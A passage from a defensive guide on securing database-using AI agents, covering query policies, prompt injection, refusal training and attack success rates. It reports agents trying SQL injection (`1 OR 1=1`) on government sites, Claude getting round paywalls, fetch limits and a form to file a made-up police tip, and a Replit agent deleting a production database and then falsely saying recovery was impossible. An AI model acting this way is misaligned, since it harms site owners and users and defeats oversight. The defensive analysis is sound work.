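The database would drop any result row that an unchecked review had contributed to. Row-level security could also hide unchecked reviews, but it evaluates each stored row separately. A data-flow policy can also depend on how a query combines rows, for example by requiring every published statistic to cover at least three people.

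The policy for reviews is stricter than it needs to be. A query that counted all the reviews would return nothing if one of them was unchecked, even though a number can't carry instructions. A bigger problem is that the database guarantees only that no query skips the check. A person or program still has to decide whether each review is safe, and that decision has all the weaknesses of filters.

*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) describes a fuller system, Passant, which enforces such policies by rewriting each query. Recording complete provenance can slow queries greatly, but Passant computes only what the policy needs and added almost no time on average across five database systems. In one test, about 30% of 1,000 updates would have made a forbidden change, such as moving a record back to an earlier stage. Passant and GPT-5.2 both stopped all of them, but Passant was about 100 times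 faster.

Passant checks one query at a time, so it can miss harm spread over several queries. For example, the rule about three people wouldn't stop the attack that subtracts one tax total from another, because each total covers many people.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole agent runs by storing every tool call and result as a row in a database. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a shirt again. During checkout, the agent reads its email to find a verification code and finds an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills. A policy requires any product number in the cart to come from the user's order history, so the system blocks the pills and tells the agent where a valid product number can come from.

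On AgentDyn, all three versions of the system reduced successful attacks to about zero, but their effects on task completion differed. Ending the run at the first violation lowered task completion by 36.2%, and a general warning lowered it by 10.5%. Specific feedback helped the agent return to its task, which raised task completion by 6.5%.

With the open model Qwen3 235B, the full system completed 61% of AgentDyn tasks and stopped every attack, a better combination of task completion and security than any of nine other defences, including CaMeL. The result is promising, but the attacks all followed one standard template. A model wrote the policies for each task, and the researchers checked them by hand. Some policies used another model to look for planted instructions, and an attacker could target that model too.

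### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL and the other fixed-plan designs trust the user's request and build the plan from it. If customer 5 asks for customer 6's address, the planning model may write a program that fetches it, and the interpreter will run that program unless a rule or a database permission forbids it. The guarantee against injection still holds when the address leaks this way, because no outside text changed the plan.

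The same is true of jailbreaks. If customer 5 persuades the model to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, the answer may need no tool call or outside data, leaving no labels to check. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues say that their system trusts users and doesn't address jailbreaking.

An honest user can also pass on an attack by copying text from a website into a request without noticing the instructions hidden in it. The planning model then treats those instructions as the user's own. GAAP is an exception because it doesn't trust the request either, but it protects only the user's private data.

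Context minimisation offers some help against hostile requests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query for current offers, then removes the customer's message so that the model writes its reply without seeing the plea for a discount. But the message still shaped the query, so the dealer has to limit what that query can reach.

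## What if the agent sends a harmful query with no attacker involved?

An agent working on an ordinary task for an honest user can write a harmful query to get around an obstacle, such as an error message, a fee or a missing permission. In 2026, researchers and AI companies described several cases in which agents seem to have done this to other people's websites.

### SQL injection in search of a school statistic

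*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, September 30, 2026) reports two failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, which the researchers attribute to AI agents. The team, which included staff of the AI research firm Transluce, worked partly from the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request and keeps copies. The agents used the archive to send requests to government sites and read the results, which left a record of their activity.

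On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the department's site for civil rights data. Requests to the site identified the survey year, the measure and the state by number. Then the state numbers became strange. Within 37 seconds, the agents tried 0, -1, 99, 999, a blank and several ways of naming two states at once, before sending this:

```
State_Id=1 OR 1=1
```

This is the trick that worked on the bookshop's old account page, but it needs no quotation mark because numbers aren't enclosed in them. The attempt failed, and the department told reporters it had seen no effect on its services.

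The agents' task was probably innocent. Many of the requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure facts online. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of racial harassment. The answer is public, and Cable and colleagues infer that someone was grading the agents on finding it and had not asked them to hack anything. The researchers could not see the agents' reasoning, so they could not tell why the agents sent such strange state numbers. A programmer might try some of them to learn how an unfamiliar site works, but `1 OR 1=1` has no legitimate meaning as a state number.

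The Canadian case involved 899 requests on May 28 and June 9, related to divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained text meant to exploit a flaw in the site. Agents also probed many other US government sites with aggressive methods short of hacking, sometimes breaking the sites' stated rules. Cable and colleagues found no case in their data of agents obtaining anything that wasn't already public.

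### How strong is the link to OpenAI?

More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department had a tag beginning with "oai", which may stand for OpenAI. Almost all of the tagged requests fit the benchmark question. But any program can add a tag to a web address, and the injection attempt's web address doesn't have one. The benchmark is also public, so another developer's agents could have been working on the same question.

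For Canada, the researchers explicitly decline to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence. They note that the tactics, including the use of Arquivo.pt, resemble activity from about the same time that they had already attributed to the company. This makes OpenAI a plausible source of both attempts but doesn't prove it.

Some news coverage was more definite. Moon (2026) names OpenAI without qualification in the headline *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*. "Infiltrated" is also too strong for what Cable and colleagues found.

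In Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026), OpenAI said it knew of reports that its models had tried to reach "publicly available information" on Canadian government sites, was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials. It neither admitted nor denied that its models sent the 13 attacks. Canada's cyber security centre saw no sign that anyone had compromised government systems.

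### Claude's workarounds

There is no such doubt about who built the model in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), because the company found the behaviour in its own records. The report, published on October 9, covers four kinds of action on real websites and servers:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
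- It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In a different kind of failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a police department a tip about a homicide that included a made-up sighting. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes from the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

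Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company doesn't say how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

A later dispute shows how hard it can be to decide whether an agent broke a rule. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) describes what is probably the fee case from Anthropic's report. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* (Kanchwala) says Claude requested a token to query a dashboard whose data the state normally sells. It got total vote counts, not individual voters' records. But Georgia officials replied that the information was available free on their public Data Hub (Tech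 Times UK, *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data*, 2026). Since Anthropic and the state disagreed about this after the fact, an agent can't be expected to settle such questions reliably during a task.

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in four tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. A working network block would have stopped all four incidents, regardless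 of what Claude believed.

### Why filters and judges may miss it

A prompt filter can't catch these cases, because the question about school counsellors is harmless and the pages the agents read presumably were too. A judge that compares each action with the user's request could also miss the problem, because an agent that tries SQL injection to find the statistic is still trying to answer the user's question.

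A search for known attack patterns works better here if it includes the requests the agent sends out. `OR` is often legitimate in the bookshop's own queries, so it is a poor warning sign there, but it does not belong in a field for a state number. Checking a random sample of requests would be much less useful. If the Education Department received one injection attempt among 200,000 requests, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have a 0.5% chance of seeing it.

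### Rules for outgoing requests

The bookshop's policy so far covers its own database and its outgoing email. Suppose the shop now gives its staff a research agent with a tool called `fetch_url`, to look up sales figures on two industry websites. Those sites have databases of their own, and the shop's restricted database role does nothing to protect them. The shop needs a separate rule, in the same simplified format as before:

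```yaml
default: deny

rules:
  - name: look-up-sales-figures
    tool: fetch_url
    allow_if:
      host: [figures.example.org, catalogue.example.com]
      redirects: only to hosts on this list
      method: GET
      parameters:
        publisher_id: whole number from 1 to 5000
        year: four digits
      requests_this_hour: fewer than 100
```

GET is the usual method for reading a page, while forms that submit information usually use POST. The table applies this rule to actions like those in the 2026 cases.

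| What the agent tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Putting `1 OR 1=1` in a number field | The value isn't a whole number |
| Making 200,000 requests in a day | The hourly limit |
| Fetching a page through a web archive | The archive isn't on the list of hosts |
| Using a shortened link to an unlisted site | The shortener isn't on the list either |
| Submitting a police tip form | The police site isn't listed, and a POST request would also break the rule |
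| Requesting a token for paid data on a listed site | Only the limit on parameters, and only if the request needs others |

The last row is the weakest because a request may satisfy every condition if a listed site issues tokens at an ordinary-looking address. The shop could list permitted pages instead of whole sites, but it would then have to update the list whenever a site changes.

Web archives, translation services and link shorteners need particular care because they can fetch from or forward to almost any other site. If the shop allowed Arquivo.pt for a harmless reason, the agent could reach a government database through it, and a log of host names would show only the archive. The request would also reach the government site from the archive, making it harder for the victim to find out who is responsible.

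A general research agent can't work from a list of two sites, but its owner can still limit its request rate, block forms, and check outgoing URLs for attack patterns. These checks are looser because the owner doesn't know which values an unfamiliar site expects. For example, they shouldn't flag a search for a book called *Now or Never* just because "or" is also an SQL keyword.

The rules also have to cover every route to the internet. An agent that can run code can bypass `fetch_url` by sending the same request with a few lines of Python. The shop should block direct connections from the agent's computer and send all traffic through a gateway. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a gateway can normally identify the site the agent contacts but can't read the full address or the contents of a form. To check parameters, the shop has to either decrypt the traffic at the gateway or make its own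 fetching tool the only route to the internet.

### After a denial

After a policy layer blocks one call, the agent can still try another. Users often want it to retry, for example when a query fails because the model misspelled a column name. But the model receives a denial the same way it receives an error, as text in the result of a tool call, and may treat the denial as another error to fix.

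It therefore helps to word errors and denials differently. An error can invite a correction, but a denial should make clear that the action isn't permitted by any route, and that the agent should stop and tell the user. The denial shouldn't identify the exact pattern that triggered it, since that would help the agent rephrase the request.

The wording is still only advice to the model, so the policy layer should also restrict what the agent can do next. After blocking an attempt to delete orders, it could refuse all writes for the rest of the task. After several denials, it could suspend the agent until a staff member has reviewed the log. This has to happen automatically, because few people could have responded to an alert within 37 seconds on the Education Department's site. The agents there tried nine odd inputs before the injection, so a limit of five would have stopped them in time.

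In tests by Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, agents finished far fewer tasks when the first violation ended the run than when they got specific feedback. Those tests used planted instructions, so the results may not apply to an agent that sends a harmful query without an attacker, but they suggest that a denial should point to a permitted alternative where one exists. In the Georgia case, an ideal message would have directed Claude to the free Data Hub. If no alternative exists, reporting that the answer is unavailable should count as an acceptable end to the task.

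### A deleted production database

An agent can also seriously damage its own user's data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin said he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It still ran a command that wiped the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

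The agent then wrote that restoring the data was impossible, but Lemkin restored it anyway. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

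Like the "only run SELECT" rule on the job site, Lemkin's instruction was only text in a prompt. The obvious remedy, a role that can't delete anything, is awkward for a coding agent, which needs to create, change and drop tables. In Postgres, a table's owner can drop it.

A better arrangement gives the agent full control of a test copy of the database with invented or anonymised data. To change the structure of the production database, the agent writes a script and tries it on the copy. A person then reviews the script, and a separate program runs it on production with a password the agent never has.

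Keeping the password away from the agent takes some work. *Smart AI Agents and Data Security* (way0utwest, 2026), a blog post on database administration, warns that an agent asked to find data might discover credentials in a file, production data on a less secure system, or an unprotected backup that it can restore. This can happen without an attacker. A company should search for these things before it installs an agent, and give the agent its own credentials that expire when the task ends.

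Backups limit the damage if all this fails, provided that the agent can't delete them too. The shop should keep them under a separate account, and someone should practise restoring them. They also need to be frequent. If the last backup was at 3 a.m. and an agent deletes the orders at 5 p.m., the shop loses 14 hours of order records. Postgres can also keep a continuous log of changes, which lets an administrator restore the database to the minute before the deletion. Backups and logs can't withdraw a false police tip or undo a request to someone else's server, so actions like these need a check before the agent takes them.

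## How far does training the model to resist help, and what does it leave to the policy layer?

Developers train models to refuse every forbidden request and ignore every planted instruction. A model that always did so would leave little for the bookshop's policy layer to block. Newer models resist attacks better, but their measured resistance depends on how hard the attacker tries, and no amount of testing can show that a model will never write a forbidden query.

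### Training a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, some of which explain how to do harmful things. The developer then trains it to act as an assistant, and refusal training is part of this stage. The developer collects forbidden requests and harmless ones on similar subjects, and rewards the model for refusing the forbidden requests and answering the harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, the model might learn to refuse any question on those subjects, even one about how a lock works.

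Adversarial training adds jailbreaks to the training examples. People or other models search for wordings that get past the refusals, the developer trains the model to refuse those too, and the search starts again on the new version. Each round fixes the jailbreaks found in that search, and often some similar ones, but doesn't guarantee that the model will resist wordings nobody has tried.

Refusal training makes a model decline a task but doesn't remove its ability to do it, so a jailbreak could still reach that ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test in a simulated social network. A version with less refusal training ran a campaign to discourage people from voting, and its median score was 29.5 out of 32. The normally trained version refused the task.

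OpenAI's models have become much better at refusing jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are per request, so they don't show how often an attacker who keeps rewording a request would fail. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better over longer runs, where an attacker can approach the forbidden request in small steps.

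Models still comply with some openly malicious requests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 such requests for a coding agent, including ones for malware, and ran each one ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time without outside safeguards. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time in a similar test, up from 66.6% for its predecessor.

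### Ranking instructions by their source

Refusal training teaches a model which requests are unacceptable from anyone. It helps less with a request to change an address, which may or may not be acceptable depending on who asked, so the model also has to consider where an instruction came from.

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources in a prompt:

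1. The system message, which holds the operator's instructions.
2. The user's messages.
3. Content from tools, such as database rows, emails and web pages.

The model should follow a user's instruction if it is consistent with the operator's instructions. If customer 5 asks for answers in French, the agent should switch to French. If customer 5 asks it to ignore the operator's rule about other customers' orders, the agent should keep following the rule. The agent should use a review as information and not follow any commands in it.

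To teach this, the developer writes prompts in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The correct answer is what the model would have written without the lower-ranked instruction. For a planted review, that is an ordinary summary of the reviews. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that such training improves resistance but requires access to the model itself, so a shop that rents its model depends on the developer to do the training. Newer datasets, such as the one in *IH-Challenge* (2026), are designed to strengthen the hierarchy in leading models.

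Open models are far from reliable at following the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which these models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites evidence that a claim of authority, such as expertise, can override the ranking. Most hierarchies have only three or four levels, which may be too few for an agent. At the bookshop, a warehouse note and a stranger's review both arrive as tool content, although the shop has much more reason to trust the note.

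### Separate channels for instructions and data

A model can respect the ranking only if it can tell where each source begins and ends. On the job site, the attacker imitated LangChain's labelled fields, and the model continued the fake record. StruQ, a method by Chen and colleagues, makes such imitation harder by borrowing an idea from the parameterised query. It has two parts:

1. Ordinary software puts the trusted instructions in one field and the outside text in another, and separates them with reserved symbols. It removes those symbols from the outside text, so an attacker can't forge a boundary.
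2. The developer trains the model on examples that include planted instructions in the data field. The correct answers follow only the instruction field.

SecAlign keeps the two fields but trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose customer 5 asks for a summary of some reviews, one of which contains a planted order to recommend a different shop. The good answer summarises the reviews, and the bad one recommends the other shop. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

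loss = −log σ( β × [ log( *P*(good) / *P*₀(good) ) − log( *P*(bad) / *P*₀(bad) ) ] )

Here *P* is the probability the model in training gives an answer, *P*₀ is the probability from the model before training, β is a constant the developer chooses, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, *P* equals *P*₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.22. StruQ's training only raises the probability of good answers, while SecAlign's also lowers the probability of the specific answer the attacker wants.

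Later methods label every token instead of only the boundaries. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. Instructional segment embeddings add a learned signal to this list for the token's level in the hierarchy. A method by Zverev and colleagues rotates the lists for all data tokens. The word "delete" then has different numbers depending on whether it came from the shop's instructions or from a review.

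With all of these methods, software can reliably attach the label, but the model has to learn how to respond to it. StruQ and a version of SecAlign were among the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks.

### How well current models resist prompt injection

In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Sol, the resistance rates in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) work out to success rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87%, or about 1 in 35, for indirect ones. These figures don't measure how often an attacker succeeds after repeated attempts.

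Gray Swan, a security company, runs a test that does count attempts. It developed the test with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. The test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public contests because they worked on many models. These results, from Anthropic's system card, give the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of attempts:

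| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and most others failed 24% to 53% of the time. Fable 5.1's failure rate was 4.1% when it operated a computer through its screen but 0.0% for ordinary tool calls, the kind the bookshop's agent makes.

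Those attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that trains an attacking system, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for an older attacker and for a newer one that Gray Swan trained longer and on more varied attacks. The probes, an extra safeguard, check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

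| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken by newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5's failure rate rose from under 3% to over 90%, although neither the model nor the scenarios changed. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions because the attacker practised on the same scenarios, and real attackers rarely know their target so well. That is fair, but it also means that a low failure rate depends as much on the attacker as on the model.

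Fable 5.1's cyberattack filter sends suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the newer test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through those requests, and none came through the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the requests sent to Opus 4.8, because the filter may have diverted the strongest attacks. Still, a company that tests only its main model could easily miss a weakness in the backup.

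Developers' results are hard to compare. OpenAI didn't break down its GPT-5.2 results by type of agent or number of attempts, and Google published only relative improvements for Gemini 3, as VentureBeat points out. VentureBeat later found that developers also used different tests. Outside testing provides some check on their figures. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

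Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. In the same round of testing, however, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A model can therefore get better at resisting planted text while getting worse at resisting hostile users, so the bookshop should check both figures. In November, Anthropic released the next version of Fable and Mythos, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

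### Can a model ever separate commands from data?

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The argument has four steps:

1. In a database, a command is something the engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A parameterised query enforces this difference, whatever the input.
2. A language model has no such difference inside it. It takes all the text so far and predicts the next token.
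3. Training, markings and filters try to add the difference to a technology that lacks it, so they can reduce the risk but not remove it.
4. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may control the model, and limit the damage that would follow.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could fix its compiler, but no equivalent fix exists for a model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI made a similar admission the same month.

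The second step proves less than it seems to, because a database also receives an ordinary string when a program pastes a username into a query, and its parser still sorts that string into commands and values. A next-token predictor could, in principle, learn not to let commands in a review influence its tool calls. It could learn this from StruQ's reserved symbols and the rotated tokens, which act as labels that the attacker can't forge.

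However, a developer can inspect the code that handles a placeholder and establish that no value will ever become a command, while nobody can yet do this for a large model's response to a label. The evidence that a model respects labels comes from trying attacks, and the Shade results show how quickly a stronger attacker can overturn it. So David C's practical conclusion holds even if a model can learn a fairly good separation. Systems such as CaMeL enforce a firmer separation in software outside the model.

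Even perfect separation of commands from information would not prevent false answers. A false claim in a review contains no command, so an agent could treat the review purely as information and still repeat the claim to customer 5.

Another reply to David C is that a flaw can matter less and less without ever disappearing. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who works on Claude at Anthropic, as saying that Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection excites him more than any of its other scores. Models have become better at resisting fixed attacks. On one version of the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to Gray Swan's data raised Opus 5's rate to 4.8%, but Fable 5.1's rate on the larger set was 1.0%.

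Lower rates do protect people. Anthropic points out that an attacker who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes earns much less if nearly every agent ignores it. But a falling rate doesn't show that the bookshop's data is safe from a carefully prepared attack. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

### What each layer can't do

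A policy layer checks tool calls, so it doesn't catch harmful text that the model writes without calling a tool. Microsoft describes its toolkit as governing what an agent does, not what the model writes, and refers developers to a separate product for filtering text. Training covers both text and tool calls but doesn't guarantee that either is safe. The table compares training, the policy layer and database permissions on five problems at the bookshop, assuming the row policies and confirmation rules described earlier.

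| Problem | Model training | Policy layer | Database permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 5 asks how to pick a neighbour's lock | Usually produces a refusal | No tool call to check | No query to check |
| A review falsely claims that a book is out of print | May make the model more cautious, but the model can't verify the claim | Allows the agent to read reviews | Allow the agent to read reviews |
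| The agent tries to delete all orders | Makes this unlikely | Blocks it if the rules are correct | Block it every time |
| Customer 5 asks for customer 6's address | May produce a refusal | Can block it if it knows who is logged in | Return no rows |
| A planted review leads the agent to change customer 5's address | Makes this unlikely | Holds the change until customer 5 confirms | Allow the change |

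Training matters most in the first two rows, where nothing else in the table helps. If a shop relied only on its policy layer, its agent could still give customers dangerous advice even though its database was protected.

### Two imperfect layers and 500 attempts

Suppose the bookshop's model follows 2% of planted instructions, which is a little better than GPT-6 Sol's result. Its policy layer stops 90% of the harmful calls that follow and misses 10%. If the two fail independently, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is:

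0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Defence | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, fails 2% | 2% | 26% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Model and policy layer | 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| The same, with a model that fails 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |
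| Database role without delete rights, for deletion through that role | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second layer helps a great deal against an attacker who gives up after 15 attempts. Making the model ten times more resistant helps as much again, and so would making the policy layer ten times better. But only the database role reduces the chance of deletion to zero, because Postgres refuses the deletion however the attacker words the request. The role doesn't rule out deletion by other routes, such as a function that runs with its creator's permissions.

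With indirect injection, 500 attempts can take little work. The attacker can post one review, and every conversation in which the agent reads it gives the attacker another attempt.

### When failures come together

Those 500 readings of one review would not be independent, just as repeated attempts to get past a filter are not. Gray Swan's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how failures can cluster. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen from 4.7% to 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some targets therefore withstood far more attempts than independence would predict, while others presumably failed within a few.

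The attacker benefits when the model and the policy layer tend to fail on the same attacks, although clustering of failures across attempts can help the defender. Suppose the policy layer relies on a second model to judge each call. A planted instruction disguised as a routine business notice might fool both models for the same reason. If the judge misses 10% of harmful calls in general but 50% of those from attacks that fool the first model, the attacker's chance of success per attempt rises from 0.2% to 1%, and the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is over 99%.

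Written rules fail differently, because the 10% of attacks they miss are the ones that use actions the rules permit. An attacker who learns which actions those are can use them in every attempt. If the bookshop lets its agent email anyone, the attacker will ask for an email instead of a deletion. The policy layer then stops nothing, and the chance that an attempt succeeds goes back to 2%.

The Shade results suggest that layers may not fail independently in practice. Attacks succeeded with probes at 20% of the rate without them for Opus 5, but at 81% for Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the four models. If the probes missed attacks independently of the model, these percentages should have been similar. Attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 may also be hard for a probe to detect, or Sonnet 5's probes may be worse. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

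### Testing the layers together

Anthropic tested browser agents with and without safeguards on their actions. It ran attacks in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. The safeguards were a setting called auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 6.04% against Fable 5. With auto mode, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 and one succeeded against Fable 5.

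This is good evidence that the combination stops attacks that a model alone would miss. But zero successes in 110 environments is still consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of environments. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they were not adapted to auto mode. The action check is a trained classifier, so the test provides little evidence about written rules. Microsoft did test written rules, but probably with a simulated model. The bookshop would learn more from testing its own rules with a real model and an attacker who can adapt to both.

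Until such tests exist, the shop can write rules that work even when the model has been fooled. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it processes, an idea from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Customer 9 has no right to change customer 5's address, so once the agent has read customer 9's review, the policy layer would refuse any address change for the rest of the conversation.

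Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the agent from looking up customer 5's orders, because customer 9 can't see them. A customer who asked about a review and then about a parcel would have to start a new conversation. The shop could instead withdraw only the tools that change records or send messages. Customer 5 could still ask about the parcel, but would have to use the account page to change the address.
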